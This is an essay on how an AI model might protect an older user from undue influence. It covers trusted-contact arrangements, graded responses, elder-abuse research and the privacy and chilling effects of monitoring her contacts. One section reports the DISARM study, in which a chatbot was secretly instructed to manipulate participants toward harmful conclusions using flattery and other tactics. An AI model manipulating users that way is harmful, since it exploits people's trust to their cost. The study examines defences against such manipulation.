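Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) defended honoring a person's earlier wishes without relying on a theory of identity. He distinguished the experiences people enjoy from their convictions about what makes a life good as a whole, which he called critical interests. His best-known example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that before her illness she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. He argued that doctors should respect it even if she was now happy.

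Dresser objected that this would sacrifice a living woman's interests to the opinions of someone who could not have known how content she would be. She also doubted that most people plan their lives around convictions like those Dworkin described. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska added that many people with dementia can still value things, not just enjoy them, so their present wishes deserve more weight than Dworkin gave them.

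Dworkin limited his argument to people who have lost the capacity to decide for themselves. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later weakens and asks for one. Dworkin thought that if the man is still competent when he asks, respect for his autonomy doesn't require doctors to ignore the request. By that reasoning, the widow should be able to cancel her arrangement in June.

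A supporter of binding could reply that manipulation can undermine a decision as badly as dementia does. That seems right, but someone would first have to show that the adviser had manipulated her. Until then, the case for holding her to her January decision for months is weak. The case for a wait of a week or two is much stronger, because her later decision still takes effect afterward. It is stronger still if only a message to a friend continues during the wait and she can still spend her money.

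### A sample arrangement

The table shows one arrangement the widow could have made in January, with a friend and her lawyer as contacts. The numbers are only reasonable guesses.

| Term | What she chooses |
|---|---|
| Scope | The assistant may check payments, account settings and blocked numbers, but not messages, calls or location |
| Signs | More than 10% of her savings going to a new recipient within a year, someone new gaining control of an account, or the blocking or removal of a contact |
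| People told | Her friend and her lawyer, who have both agreed |
| Content of a notice | The type of event and a request to get in touch with her, without names or amounts |
| Leaving | She can remove either contact at once, but ending the whole arrangement takes 14 days, and any remaining contact hears that she has asked to end it |
| Expiry | One year |
| Renewal | She has to renew it herself, after reviewing the contacts and the signs |

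In June, when she tells the assistant to block her friend's number, it does so immediately and tells her that it will inform her lawyer. The lawyer knows how long the two women have been friends and might ring to ask if everything is all right. When she then asks to transfer her savings, the lawyer gets a second notice. If the adviser persuades her to cancel the arrangement that evening, it continues for another 14 days, and the lawyer learns of the cancellation too.

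The notices don't stop the transfer. If she wanted time for someone to reach her before the money went, she would have to add a short hold on the payment. An adviser who knew the terms could still have her cancel the arrangement, wait 14 days and then request the transfer, when neither the hold nor the notices would apply. The adviser could avoid any other protection she added the same way, so the notice that she is cancelling may be the most valuable one her lawyer gets.

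She could also choose a milder version, in which cancellation takes effect at once and the assistant sends a final message saying the arrangement has ended. This hardly binds her, but people cancel services for many reasons, and a lawyer who heard only that she had cancelled this one might reasonably do nothing.

Principals have the right to drop one contact immediately because some people change for good reasons. The man who comes out at 66 may have named his wife as a contact, and the woman who leaves a controlling partner may have named him. Neither can safely wait two weeks, so the assistant should stop informing the removed person at once and should not tell them why. The adviser could use the same rule to remove the widow's friend, but then her lawyer would hear about it. The rule fails if the principal has only one contact or if the partner chose both.

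New contacts need a delay too. The adviser could have the widow add him as a contact, which would look like extra protection, and he would then learn whenever she tried to move money out of his reach. A 14-day wait before a new contact receives anything, with a notice to the existing contacts, would give them time to ask about the addition.

The one-year limit is meant to stop an arrangement she has forgotten about from running for a decade. Some of the Dutch patients and professionals had the same concern about directives that nobody updated. The limit does little to protect her from being bound, because the cancellation rule already lets her leave within 14 days. Automatic renewal would be more convenient, and would protect her better if an influencer appeared in the eleventh month, but it would treat her silence as consent. If she lets the arrangement lapse, the assistant could tell both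 contacts that it has ended, as it would if she cancelled.

### When the trusted contact is the influencer

The adviser may already know the widow when she sets up the arrangement, and if he helps her do it, he will probably suggest himself as a contact. The Dutch rules deal with this by having an independent psychiatrist see the patient before the directive takes effect. A psychologist interviewed by van Melle and colleagues described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner had none, and thought the partner and the professionals should each check the other's influence on the directive. As a simpler check, the widow could talk privately with her lawyer before the arrangement starts about why she chose each contact. This would help little if the adviser had also chosen the lawyer.

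If a contact stands to gain from a payment, the assistant can always send the notice about that payment only to the other contact. This rule is simpler than FINRA's exception, which depends on a firm's suspicions. An influencer could get around it by having the money sent to a relative or a company, but he would have to involve more people.

It also helps that neither contact can veto anything. The Russian nobleman gave his wife the power to hold him to his promise, so he would have had no escape if she had been the one manipulating him. A dishonest contact under the widow's arrangement would learn that something had happened, but not whom she had paid or how much. That could still harm her. For example, a son who has been living off his mother would want to know that she had just given someone else control of her account.

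Some people have nobody suitable to name. Cecilia Clare would very likely have chosen Richard Clark, since she had nobody closer. A lawyer or social worker could have taken the second place, but she would have had to find and perhaps pay one, and Clark had already talked her out of paying for another lawyer.

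## What to do when influence is suspected

Most people will never set up an arrangement like the widow's, and many of those who do will have nobody suitable to name. Without a trusted contact, their assistants would have to decide what to do about a suspicion. They could block a payment, but most of the milder options need much less evidence.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Can it be undone? | How it can go wrong |
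|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an open question | A large or irreversible decision | Yes | She hears an accusation, or the influencer coaches her answer |
| Supply missing information | A relevant fact she may not have | Mostly, if the assistant corrects its mistakes | The assistant picks facts that favour one side |
| Suggest independent advice | Nobody without a stake has seen the terms | Yes | The influencer recommends the adviser |
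| State the concern | A specific fact that she can check | No, she can't unhear it | She defends the influencer and stops confiding in the assistant |
| Delay | A grave decision and an unanswered question | Yes, unless there is a deadline | She loses a purchase, or the influencer uses the time |
| Tell a third party | Her advance agreement, or signs of serious danger | No | The news reaches the influencer or starts a family feud |
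| Decline to act | Strong evidence that the wish is not her own | Usually, if she can act without the assistant | She hands her accounts to the influencer |

The order is approximate. The widow could still go to her bank and make the transfer herself, so a refusal isn't necessarily the harshest response. If she were housebound and paid for everything through the assistant, though, a refusal would amount to freezing her money. Telling a relative doesn't stop her from doing anything, but the relative will still know about her finances years later.

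Mild responses can also go wrong. If an assistant mentioned two complaints against the adviser's firm but not that his licence was valid, it would be steering the principal with true statements. Independent advice helps only if the person giving it asks questions. Fannie Moses saw an independent lawyer, but he only wrote down what she wanted.

### An experiment on warnings

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings can protect people while a chatbot is manipulating them. In the study, 488 American adults asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful conclusion, such as taking big risks with their money, and could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

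An interface called DISARM interrupted 238 of the participants after the chatbot's third reply to warn them that the chatbot could be manipulative. After that, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Participants who clicked on the reply saw the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive behind it. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without any warnings.

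Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. On average, those without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion, compared with 3.3 points for those with warnings.

Smith and colleagues distinguish recognising manipulation from resisting it. People can see that advice is biased and follow it anyway, or miss the manipulation but stick to their own judgement. In the experiment, the warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but lowered people's intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Participants who had the interface showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, although some of those messages came before the first warning.

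When they did push back, they disputed the content of the advice about six times as often as they questioned the chatbot's motives. Those who disputed the content tended to change their beliefs less, while questioning the chatbot's motives had no clear link to the direction in which beliefs changed. People who are hard to persuade may argue more, so this doesn't prove that arguing protects anyone. But the finding is a modest reason for an assistant to help the widow question the deal before it says anything about the man.

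The researchers also worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people while implying that it is safe to keep talking. The widow might reason that her assistant would speak up if the adviser went too far, and so see him more often. Smith and colleagues suggest giving people clear ways to leave. Their experiment couldn't measure whether anyone would have left, because participants had to send at least seven messages.

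A real assistant would probably get worse results than DISARM did. The interface identified manipulative replies using the chatbot's own plan for each one. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs at all. Only 14 participants were over 65, and none of them had spent three months becoming fond of the chatbot.

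Every participant was talking to a manipulator, so the experiment doesn't show how a false warning would affect a client's trust in an honest adviser. The client would presumably lose much of that trust too. In the earlier example, three in four alarms were false, so most of the advisers the assistant warned about would lose trust undeservedly.

### Warnings about someone the principal trusts

Warnings can help people who have already been victims of fraud. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues warned past victims about telephone scams, then had a former telemarketer call them with a mock scam two or four weeks later. People who had been warned were less likely to accept outright, even if the warning had described a different scam. Warnings about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but their effect faded with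 time. So an assistant should probably give a specific warning shortly before the decision. However, the caller in this study was a stranger, so the results don't show whether a warning would help the widow refuse a friend.

Learning about an adviser's conflict of interest can make his advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they heard about the conflict from someone other than the adviser, could decide in private, or could change their minds later. An assistant could offer its principal all three, as long as the adviser wasn't present.

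Sinclair, Hood and Wright found no evidence in 2014 for the common belief that criticising someone's partner drives the couple closer together, which Driscoll, Davis and Lipetz had reported in 1972 as the "Romeo and Juliet effect". If anything, the 2014 study found that couples whose families and friends disapproved had worse relationships. Criticism may still damage the critic's standing, which is a serious risk for an assistant that the principal can switch off.

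Who raises the criticism also matters. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) found that people took criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider, largely because they assumed the member meant well. The woman who joined a strict religious community might listen to doubts from another believer. Her assistant would have a harder time getting her to listen, particularly if her uncle had paid for the assistant.

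Chayn's *It's something else*, a guide from a non-profit that supports abuse survivors, advises people who think a loved one is caught in a romance scam to start with curiosity. They might ask whether their loved one has spoken to the other person by video, or offer to search for that person's photograph together. Confronting the loved one too directly may make them defensive. Kandala and colleagues likewise chose reflective questions for EchoGuard, because telling someone that a friend is guilt-tripping them makes the judgement for them. This advice is sensible, but it rests on experience and psychological theory rather than on trials with real victims.

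### Helping clients with their own goals

Many older victims of abuse turn down help. Storey (2024) cites refusal rates of 13% to 58% among those already in contact with services. A programme in Maine called RISE tries to avoid this by starting with what the client wants. Adult Protective Services (APS) refers clients to RISE's caseworkers, who can stay involved long after an investigation would have closed.

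The advocates combine four methods, according to *RISE* (Burnes, Connolly and colleagues, 2023). Motivational interviewing helps clients work out their own reasons for change. Supported decision-making helps them make choices without handing them to someone else. Restorative justice tries to repair the harm between the people involved. "Teaming" builds lasting support around both the client and the person accused of harming them (MacNeil, Connolly and colleagues, 2023).

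Clients often ask for help for the person accused of harming them. *Using RISE in Cases Diverting Defendants in Elder Abuse Scenarios* (Connolly, Ulrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the goals of Adult Protective Services (APS) clients often included treatment for someone else, in many cases the relative who was harming them. Some had been reluctant to report the harm because they feared losing a carer, ending up in a care home, or seeing someone they loved punished.

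Of the people referred to RISE, 94% accept its services, and only 4.5% of those drop out. Among active clients, 72.9% said they were better able to cope and make safe decisions, and 66.8% reported progress on their goals. These are good results, though clients who stay in a programme are likely to be the ones it suits.

*Effect of RISE on Repeat Elder Abuse and Self-Neglect Investigations* (Lewis, MacNeil and colleagues, 2023) compared 154 RISE cases with 1,793 that received only the usual APS services. The RISE cases were much harder. In 49% of them, APS had substantiated at least two earlier allegations, compared with 6% of the others. After adjusting for such differences, the study estimated that RISE cut the probability of a repeat investigation by 55 percentage points among those who took part, and would have cut it by 26 points if all the clients had taken part.

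An effect that large calls for some caution. APS workers chose whom to refer, so the result depends on how well the statistical model corrected for their choices. RISE's developers also helped evaluate it, and *Replicating the RISE-APS elder abuse and self-neglect intervention model in new contexts* (Marnfeldt, Madson Cox and colleagues, 2026) encourages independent researchers to test it. A repeat investigation also depends on somebody making a report to APS, and a worried neighbour might now ring the advocate instead.

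A study in Hong Kong gives some support for parts of the approach. Yan, To and colleagues (2024) gave 33 older people a 90-minute session of motivational interviewing and three shorter ones. Abuse became less severe for them than for 28 people in a control group, and their confidence in their own abilities rose more. The study's title calls it a randomised trial, but the two groups already differed in income, frailty and severity of abuse at the start, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

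Programmes for people who might do the harm have had mixed results. *Acceptability of an Intervention to Prevent Older Adult Mistreatment Among Family Caregivers* describes two for relatives looking after someone with dementia. START reduced carers' anxiety and depression but didn't reduce mistreatment. COACH, which gave carers up to twelve weekly coaching sessions, did reduce it. Both might help exhausted relatives, but neither was designed for people who set out to take someone's money.

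The Maine Monitor reports on an older woman who was close to eviction when an advocate began helping her keep her flat. During that time, the woman invited someone to live with her. The advocate soon found out that the new housemate was controlling the woman's medication, money and ability to leave the house. The advocate was able to find this out because she was already helping with something the woman cared about.

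The widow's assistant could start from her goals too. If she wants company, it could help her find some that doesn't depend on the adviser. If she wants his business to do well, it could work out how much she can afford to invest without running short. But it couldn't meet with the two of them, as an advocate might.

### When the influencer may be reading

If the adviser set up the widow's phone and knows her passcode, he could see the assistant's question on her lock screen, hear the answer through a speaker in the kitchen, or find both later in her chat history. He could also pose as her and reply.

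Chayn suggests that people whose money is controlled by someone else open email and bank accounts that only they can use, clear and secure their browser, review shared accounts and keep a record of the abuse. Some banks offer confidential services or "safe accounts". Chayn's pages also have a button for leaving the site quickly. An assistant could pass on this advice, but it should be careful about making the changes itself, because a new password or an empty browser history might alert someone who regularly checks the principal's phone.

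The safest first question is one that would do no harm if the adviser read it. "How would you get this money back if you needed it?" is safer than "Is he pressuring you?" because it is an ordinary question about any investment, while the second could start an argument if he saw it. The assistant should keep names and worries out of notifications, and it shouldn't raise the subject aloud when the adviser might be in the room.

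The assistant's own notes are also a risk. A file describing the adviser as a possible manipulator would be useful to him and, if he were innocent, unfair to him. The assistant would do better to record facts, such as the terms of the transfer, and leave out its speculation about him. It can't solve the problem by denying that the file exists, because that would mean lying to its principal.

A report to the authorities can also cast suspicion on the wrong person. In a focus group run by Marnfeldt and colleagues, one APS manager said the agency could tell an advocate what the allegations were, but not who had made the report. If the widow's assistant reported the adviser and an investigator visited the widow, she might well blame her two old friends. The adviser has been telling her for months that they were after her money, and the visit would seem to confirm it.

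If the widow says she is afraid of someone, the assistant should offer to put her in touch with a domestic-abuse service, at a time and on a device she considers safe. An experienced advocate can help her plan for what the other person might do when he finds out that she has sought help.

### What developers' rules leave open

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its Claude models to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It also rejects naive instruction-following and asks the models to care about people's "deep interests and intentions". The first principle favours making the widow's transfer, and the second favours at least asking about it. Together they support the milder responses, but they don't settle how sure a model should be before it delays a payment or tells anyone.

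Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, but it thinks rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. The widow's case arguably meets all three conditions, so Anthropic's reasoning supports a fixed rule for it, such as a short delay before any very large payment to a new recipient. Anthropic also warns that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person. An assistant that recommended a lawyer before every payment would have the same fault.

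OpenAI's rules are in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command, which resolves conflicts between instructions by ranking them according to who gave them. In the same paper, the company puts benefit to users ahead of time spent in its products and calls for care with side effects in the real world. The chain of command is little help with the widow, because her instruction comes from the right person but may express somebody else's wishes.

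OpenAI says an earlier edition of its Model Spec included a section on balancing user autonomy with precautions against harm or abuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists that edition's rules, including protecting people's privacy and trying to prevent imminent real-world harm. These two rules could conflict in the widow's case, since privacy is a reason not to call her lawyer, while preventing harm may be a reason to call. The decision could depend on whether losing one's savings counts as imminent harm. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature avoids this conflict by getting the user's agreement beforehand, but it covers only self-harm.

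### One suspicion from start to finish

Suppose the widow has named no trusted contact, and her assistant looks into only grave decisions. In the earlier two-stage example, 120 of the 1,100 people who made a grave decision were under undue influence. When she asks to transfer her savings, the probability that she is under undue influence is therefore about 11%, or odds of 120 to 980. The later figures are invented for illustration and calculated as if each new sign were independent.

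1. The assistant asks how she would get the money back if she needed it for a care home. She answers that the adviser has promised she can withdraw it at any time.
2. It reads the agreement she has been given and finds a 20% charge on withdrawals in the first five years. It tells her this, and also that his licence is valid. If such a contradiction is four times as common when there is undue influence, the odds become 480 to 980, and the probability rises to 33%.
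3. It suggests showing the agreement to a lawyer he didn't choose, and offers to book half an hour. She says that lawyers only want fees.
4. It states a concern about the agreement, which is that she might not be able to pay for care without losing a fifth of what she withdrew. It says nothing about the adviser's motives, because the charge could be his firm's standard term.
5. She tells it to go ahead and to block her two friends' numbers. It blocks them, since she can easily reverse that. If people under undue influence are twice as likely to make such a request, the odds are now 960 to 980, or just under 50%. It delays the transfer for a week, tells her when the delay will end, and reminds her that she can go to the bank herself.
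6. It tells nobody else. She hasn't agreed to that or said that she is afraid, and the people it might have rung are the friends she has just blocked.
7. On the fifth day she changes her mind about the lawyer and sees one alone. The adviser agrees in writing to drop the charge, and when the week ends she repeats her instruction. If this outcome is only a third as common under undue influence, the odds fall to 320 to 980, or about 25%. That is too low to justify declining, so the assistant sends the money.

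If those figures were right, about one in four of the people who reached this point would still be acting on someone else's wishes, and the assistant would have made the transfer for all of them.

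## Privacy and chilling effects

An assistant that checks a widow's messages and calls for undue influence also monitors the people who contact her. An old friend wrote to her all winter about her own husband's drinking. Her doctor phones with test results, and her priest has written to ask why she no longer comes to Mass. The widow chose to have an assistant, but none of these people agreed to let it judge whether they were manipulating her.

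Principals' contacts also far outnumber the influencers the assistant is looking for. Suppose each of the 10,000 principals in the earlier example has 20 regular contacts, and each of the 200 under undue influence has one influencer. Relationship monitoring would then assess 200,000 people to find 200, and 99.9% of them would be innocent. The two-stage design, in which the assistant asks only about the person behind a grave decision, would involve about 1,100 people.

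### What is wrong if nothing leaks

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), the friend can lose privacy even if the assistant never reveals what it reads. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence". A change in any of them can breach the norms even if the words stay the same. A patient who tells her doctor that she drinks expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer.

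Nissenbaum accepts that a breach can be justified if the new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Three of the widow's conversations illustrate this.

The friend sent the messages about her husband to the widow in confidence. The widow might repeat the story to her sister or privately wonder why her friend was telling her, and most friendships survive both. But friends don't expect a confidant to continually judge their motives. Much of the value of such a friendship comes from being able to write "you're the only one who understands" without considering how it looks. Monitoring subjects what was said in confidence to assessment and does little for the friendship in return, so it fails the test.

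A doctor's appointment is a less clear case. Patients often bring a relative to help them remember what the doctor said, and an assistant that noted the dose would serve the same purpose. If it also assessed whether the doctor was gaining power over the patient, the doctor might reasonably become more guarded. The assistant would also hear the doctor ask whether anyone at home frightened her, a question doctors try to ask when the patient is alone. Taking notes is acceptable here, but using the same recording to assess the doctor's influence is not.

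The adviser's email proposing the transfer is the easiest one to justify reading. Clients show such proposals to lawyers, accountants and rival firms, and an honest adviser expects this, so checking his terms fits the norms of financial advice. If the email also mentions his mother's funeral, the assistant has no need to analyse that part, which he wrote to someone he regarded as a friend.

Jenkins and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether the theory can cope with AI agents, which act in many settings at once. Some would discard it because agents have no settled norms yet, while others would keep the basic idea and change how developers apply it. The norms of friendship and medicine seem settled enough for these three cases. It is less clear that software counts as a recipient, since few people object to spam filters reading their email. However, a relationship monitor is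 much more like a human listener, because it forms a lasting view of a person and may act on it, whereas a spam filter decides what to do with a message.

Norms could also change if every phone assessed its owner's friends, because people would come to expect it. Under Nissenbaum's theory, that expectation wouldn't be enough to justify the practice, which would still have to serve the purposes of friendship.

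### Recording law and professional confidences

US federal law lets one party to a conversation record it without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. About a dozen states require everyone's consent for at least some conversations. California requires it for any confidential conversation, and anyone recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation. A widow there couldn't lawfully leave a microphone running in her kitchen while a friend talked about her marriage, unless the friend agreed or had no reason to expect privacy.

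Written messages raise fewer problems under these laws because the friend knows the widow will have a copy. But California separately forbids outsiders to read messages in transit without the consent of all parties, so a court might have to decide whether the assistant is the widow's own tool or an outsider.

Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, considered a similar question in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025). The plaintiffs had phoned companies such as Verizon, whose customer service lines used Google software to transcribe calls and suggest replies. Lin refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that Google could count as an outsider if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models, whether or not it had done so. This early ruling addressed only the plaintiffs' allegations and did not decide whether Google broke the law. But it suggests that a developer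 who wants its assistant to count as the widow's tool should make itself unable to use her conversations for its own purposes.

The plaintiff in *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, a class action filed in California in August 2025, was not a customer of Otter, which makes an AI note-taker. He alleged that Otter had recorded him in an online meeting because another participant used the note-taker, and that it had trained its models on such recordings. The widow's friend would be in much the same position.

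Professional privilege, which keeps certain conversations out of court, protects doctors and priests less than they might hope. In most US states, medical privilege belongs to the patient and attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, so a principal may generally reveal what their doctor or lawyer told them. They may also lose the protection by letting an outsider listen. Courts make exceptions for people who help a client and lawyer communicate, such as interpreters, but a monitor checking the lawyer for manipulation doesn't fit that description very well.

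In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and its developer's terms did not promise confidentiality. Although that case didn't involve an assistant listening to a lawyer, a careful lawyer might ask the widow to leave her phone outside, which would also protect her privacy. In a 2025 opinion, the New York City Bar advised lawyers to get a client's consent before using an AI tool to record their conversations. The widow's lawyer could fairly expect her to ask for consent too.

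### The household exemption in Europe

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to what people do in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", so a widow can keep an address book and her friend's letters without owing the friend any duties under that law.

The EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption in *Ryneš* (2014). František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera on his house after repeated attacks on his family and property. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom objected to the filming. The court held that the exemption didn't apply because the camera covered a public space. It added that the law could still take account of Ryneš's interest in protecting his family, so losing the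 exemption didn't make the filming unlawful in itself.

By this reasoning, an assistant that analysed letters on the widow's own computer would have a fair claim to the exemption, but its claim would be much weaker if it listened through her phone in a café. Capturing sound can be a problem even near the home. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English county court judge found that a neighbour's security devices could pick up conversations from much further away than was needed to prevent crime.

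The developer has less protection than the widow because, according to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. A developer that analysed the friend's messages on its own servers would therefore need a lawful basis, and would have to meet stricter conditions for information about health, sex life, religion or politics. It would normally also have to tell the friend about the processing, although there are exceptions.

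The adviser would have the same rights. He could ask the developer for any assessment it held of him, and ask it to correct mistakes.

### Searches and reading after June 2013

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or contact because someone is, or may be, watching them. Much of the evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

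The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. Together, the articles averaged about 2.78 million views a month before the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of about 19%. Using a statistical model that allowed for the earlier trend, Penney estimated an immediate drop of over 30%.

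The article on Hamas distorted these figures because its readership soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, views immediately dropped by just under 25%, and went from growing by 41,421 a month to shrinking by 26,092 a month. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15% that June. Penney subtracted this, leaving a drop of about 10%, about a third of the "almost 30 percent" that Keller reported in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*.

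Even the 10% may be too high. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent people to articles about terrorism shortly before the revelations, which would make the later fall look steeper. Penney also had no true control group, because the news could have affected anyone. He asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint, though Penney read it as a sign of avoidance.

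Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had people rate 282 Google search terms for sensitivity and compared search volumes in eleven countries before and after June 2013, according to The Living Library. Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* reports that US searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by around 5%. In other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". That finding is more relevant to the widow's friends, who have more reason to worry about their marriages and health than about terrorism.

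StatsChat (2014) pointed out that searches in other categories fell by a similar amount, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to fear of the government. Google's data also measure each term's share of searches rather than the number of searches. Some people probably switched to another search engine, since traffic to DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, rose after the revelations. Sören Preibusch found in 2015 that people's attempts to protect their privacy faded quickly.

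*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Penney and others, which found that views of Wikipedia articles on period-tracking apps fell after the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision on abortion.

### Experiments with reminders

Researchers can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other events by reminding only some people of it. Elizabeth Stoycheff told about half of 255 Americans that the NSA monitors people online, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State. Overall, the reminder made no difference to whether they would comment on or share the post. But Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that when people who supported or tolerated surveillance thought about being watched, they spoke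 up more if they believed that most people agreed with them and less if they didn't. This is plausible, but a pattern among subgroups of 255 people could easily be due to chance.

In a later experiment with 540 Americans, Stoycheff used a website privacy notice that mentioned either tracking cookies or content moderation. Both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie notice made people less willing to express political views. Citing national security eased some of the fear without reducing this chilling effect. Similarly, if a developer explained to the widow's friends that the monitoring was for her protection, they might be less afraid but still hesitate to speak openly.

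*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment so far. For six weeks, 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland received a short news article every three days on a sensitive subject such as online dating. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting a version about data collection. For example, one article reported new abortion bans in US states, and its data collection version described women deleting period-tracking apps because of such bans. Because the version varied, the researchers could compare each person with themselves.

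After reading articles about data collection, people's comfort with sharing an opinion on the subject fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information fell by 13%, and their odds of feeling comfortable disclosing something about themselves fell by 23%. People who happened to receive more of these articles were not consistently less comfortable overall, so the effect may have been brief.

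The articles raised participants' sense of being watched only slightly, from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5, while their comfort with sharing opinions fell by more. Reading about somebody harmed by their data may have made people uneasy for reasons other than feeling watched, such as sympathy or a new awareness of the subject's risks. Participants also mostly reported how comfortable they felt, not what they later did.

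Some studies found no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment with 500 mostly female Austrian students, in which teaching them about data collection did not make them more inhibited. Overall, the evidence supports a small effect of surveillance on ordinary people, but not the idea that most of them fall silent.

### From the state to a private assistant

The widow's assistant can't arrest anyone, which is the best reason to expect it to have a weaker chilling effect than NSA surveillance. The worst it can do to the friend is turn the widow against her. People may also fear software less than they fear other people. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people do a health interview with an animated character. Those who thought the character was fully automated reported less fear of revealing things about themselves than those who thought a person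 was controlling it.

A Wikipedia reader in 2013 could assume that the NSA had no interest in him, whereas the friend would know that the assistant assessed every message she sent. Its assessment could also affect a friendship of thirty years, which may matter more to her than a remote chance of trouble with the government. The health interview differs too, because people were talking about themselves to a machine that could not affect their friendships.

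*Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) found that people respond to corporate and government surveillance in partly different ways. Strycharz and Segijn (2024) compared American and Dutch media users in *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance in Digital Communication* and found that the effects varied by country and by how companies collected the data. The percentages for 2013 are therefore a poor guide to how the widow's friends would behave.

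Penney (2017) surveyed more than 1,200 internet users for *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*. People said they would hold back online even when legal action was aimed at someone else in their social network, and women and younger people were more likely to say so. If the assistant wrongly accused one of the principal's friends, the others would probably hear about it and write more carefully too.

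The developer could warn every contact that the assistant was reading their messages. That would be honest, and some laws would require it, but a warning can also make people hold back. The Living Library's *Sharing is Daring* describes an experiment suggesting that prominent privacy notices can trigger the inhibition that privacy law is meant to prevent. Saying nothing would avoid this only until somebody found out. The friends might then react as Snowden's readers did, and also resent that the widow had known.

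### Older people and listening machines

Relatives already monitor many older people with cameras, motion sensors and location trackers. In *Willingness of Older Adults to Share Data and Privacy Concerns After Exposure to Unobtrusive In-home Monitoring* (2013), Linda Boise and colleagues surveyed 119 older people who had sensors in their homes and software recording their computer use. More than 72% accepted the monitoring and were willing to share the data with a doctor or relative. But 60% had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns increased over the first year. The participants had volunteered for the research, so other older people might well be less willing to be monitored or to share their data.

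Relatives may not realise how much the person minds being monitored. Clara Berridge and Terrie Fox Wetle interviewed older people and their adult children for *Why Older Adults and Their Children Disagree About In-Home Surveillance Technology, Sensors, and Tracking* (2020). The children liked the technologies more than their parents did, and underestimated how well their parents could understand them and how much their parents wanted a say. In a 2010 study of location tracking for people with dementia, Ruth Landau and colleagues held focus groups with relatives and professional carers, but not with the people who would wear the trackers. The participants tried to balance safety against autonomy.

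The study that comes closest to constant monitoring at home is *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), by Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues in Helsinki. Ten households let them install cameras and microphones and log their phones, computers, televisions and loyalty cards. Over six months, some participants became annoyed or anxious and found ways to keep things from the cameras. They gradually got used to the surveillance, even if they disliked it. Developers may be wrong to find this reassuring, because people who have learned to have their private conversations elsewhere can look as if they no longer mind.

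Visitors have less chance to adapt. For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Josephine Lau, Benjamin Zimmerman and Florian Schaub interviewed 17 people who owned a smart speaker and 17 who didn't. The owners had few worries about privacy and rarely used the privacy controls. But they had tensions with others in the home, who had not chosen the speaker and had less control over it.

Patients became less willing to accept AI note-takers in doctors' surgeries when they learned more about who was listening. In a 2025 study by Katharine Lawrence and colleagues, about 82% of patients said they would consent to an AI note-taker after hearing a basic description, but only 55% would after hearing about its features, the storage of their data and the companies involved. Unlike these patients, who stood to benefit from better notes, the widow's friend would get nothing from being assessed.

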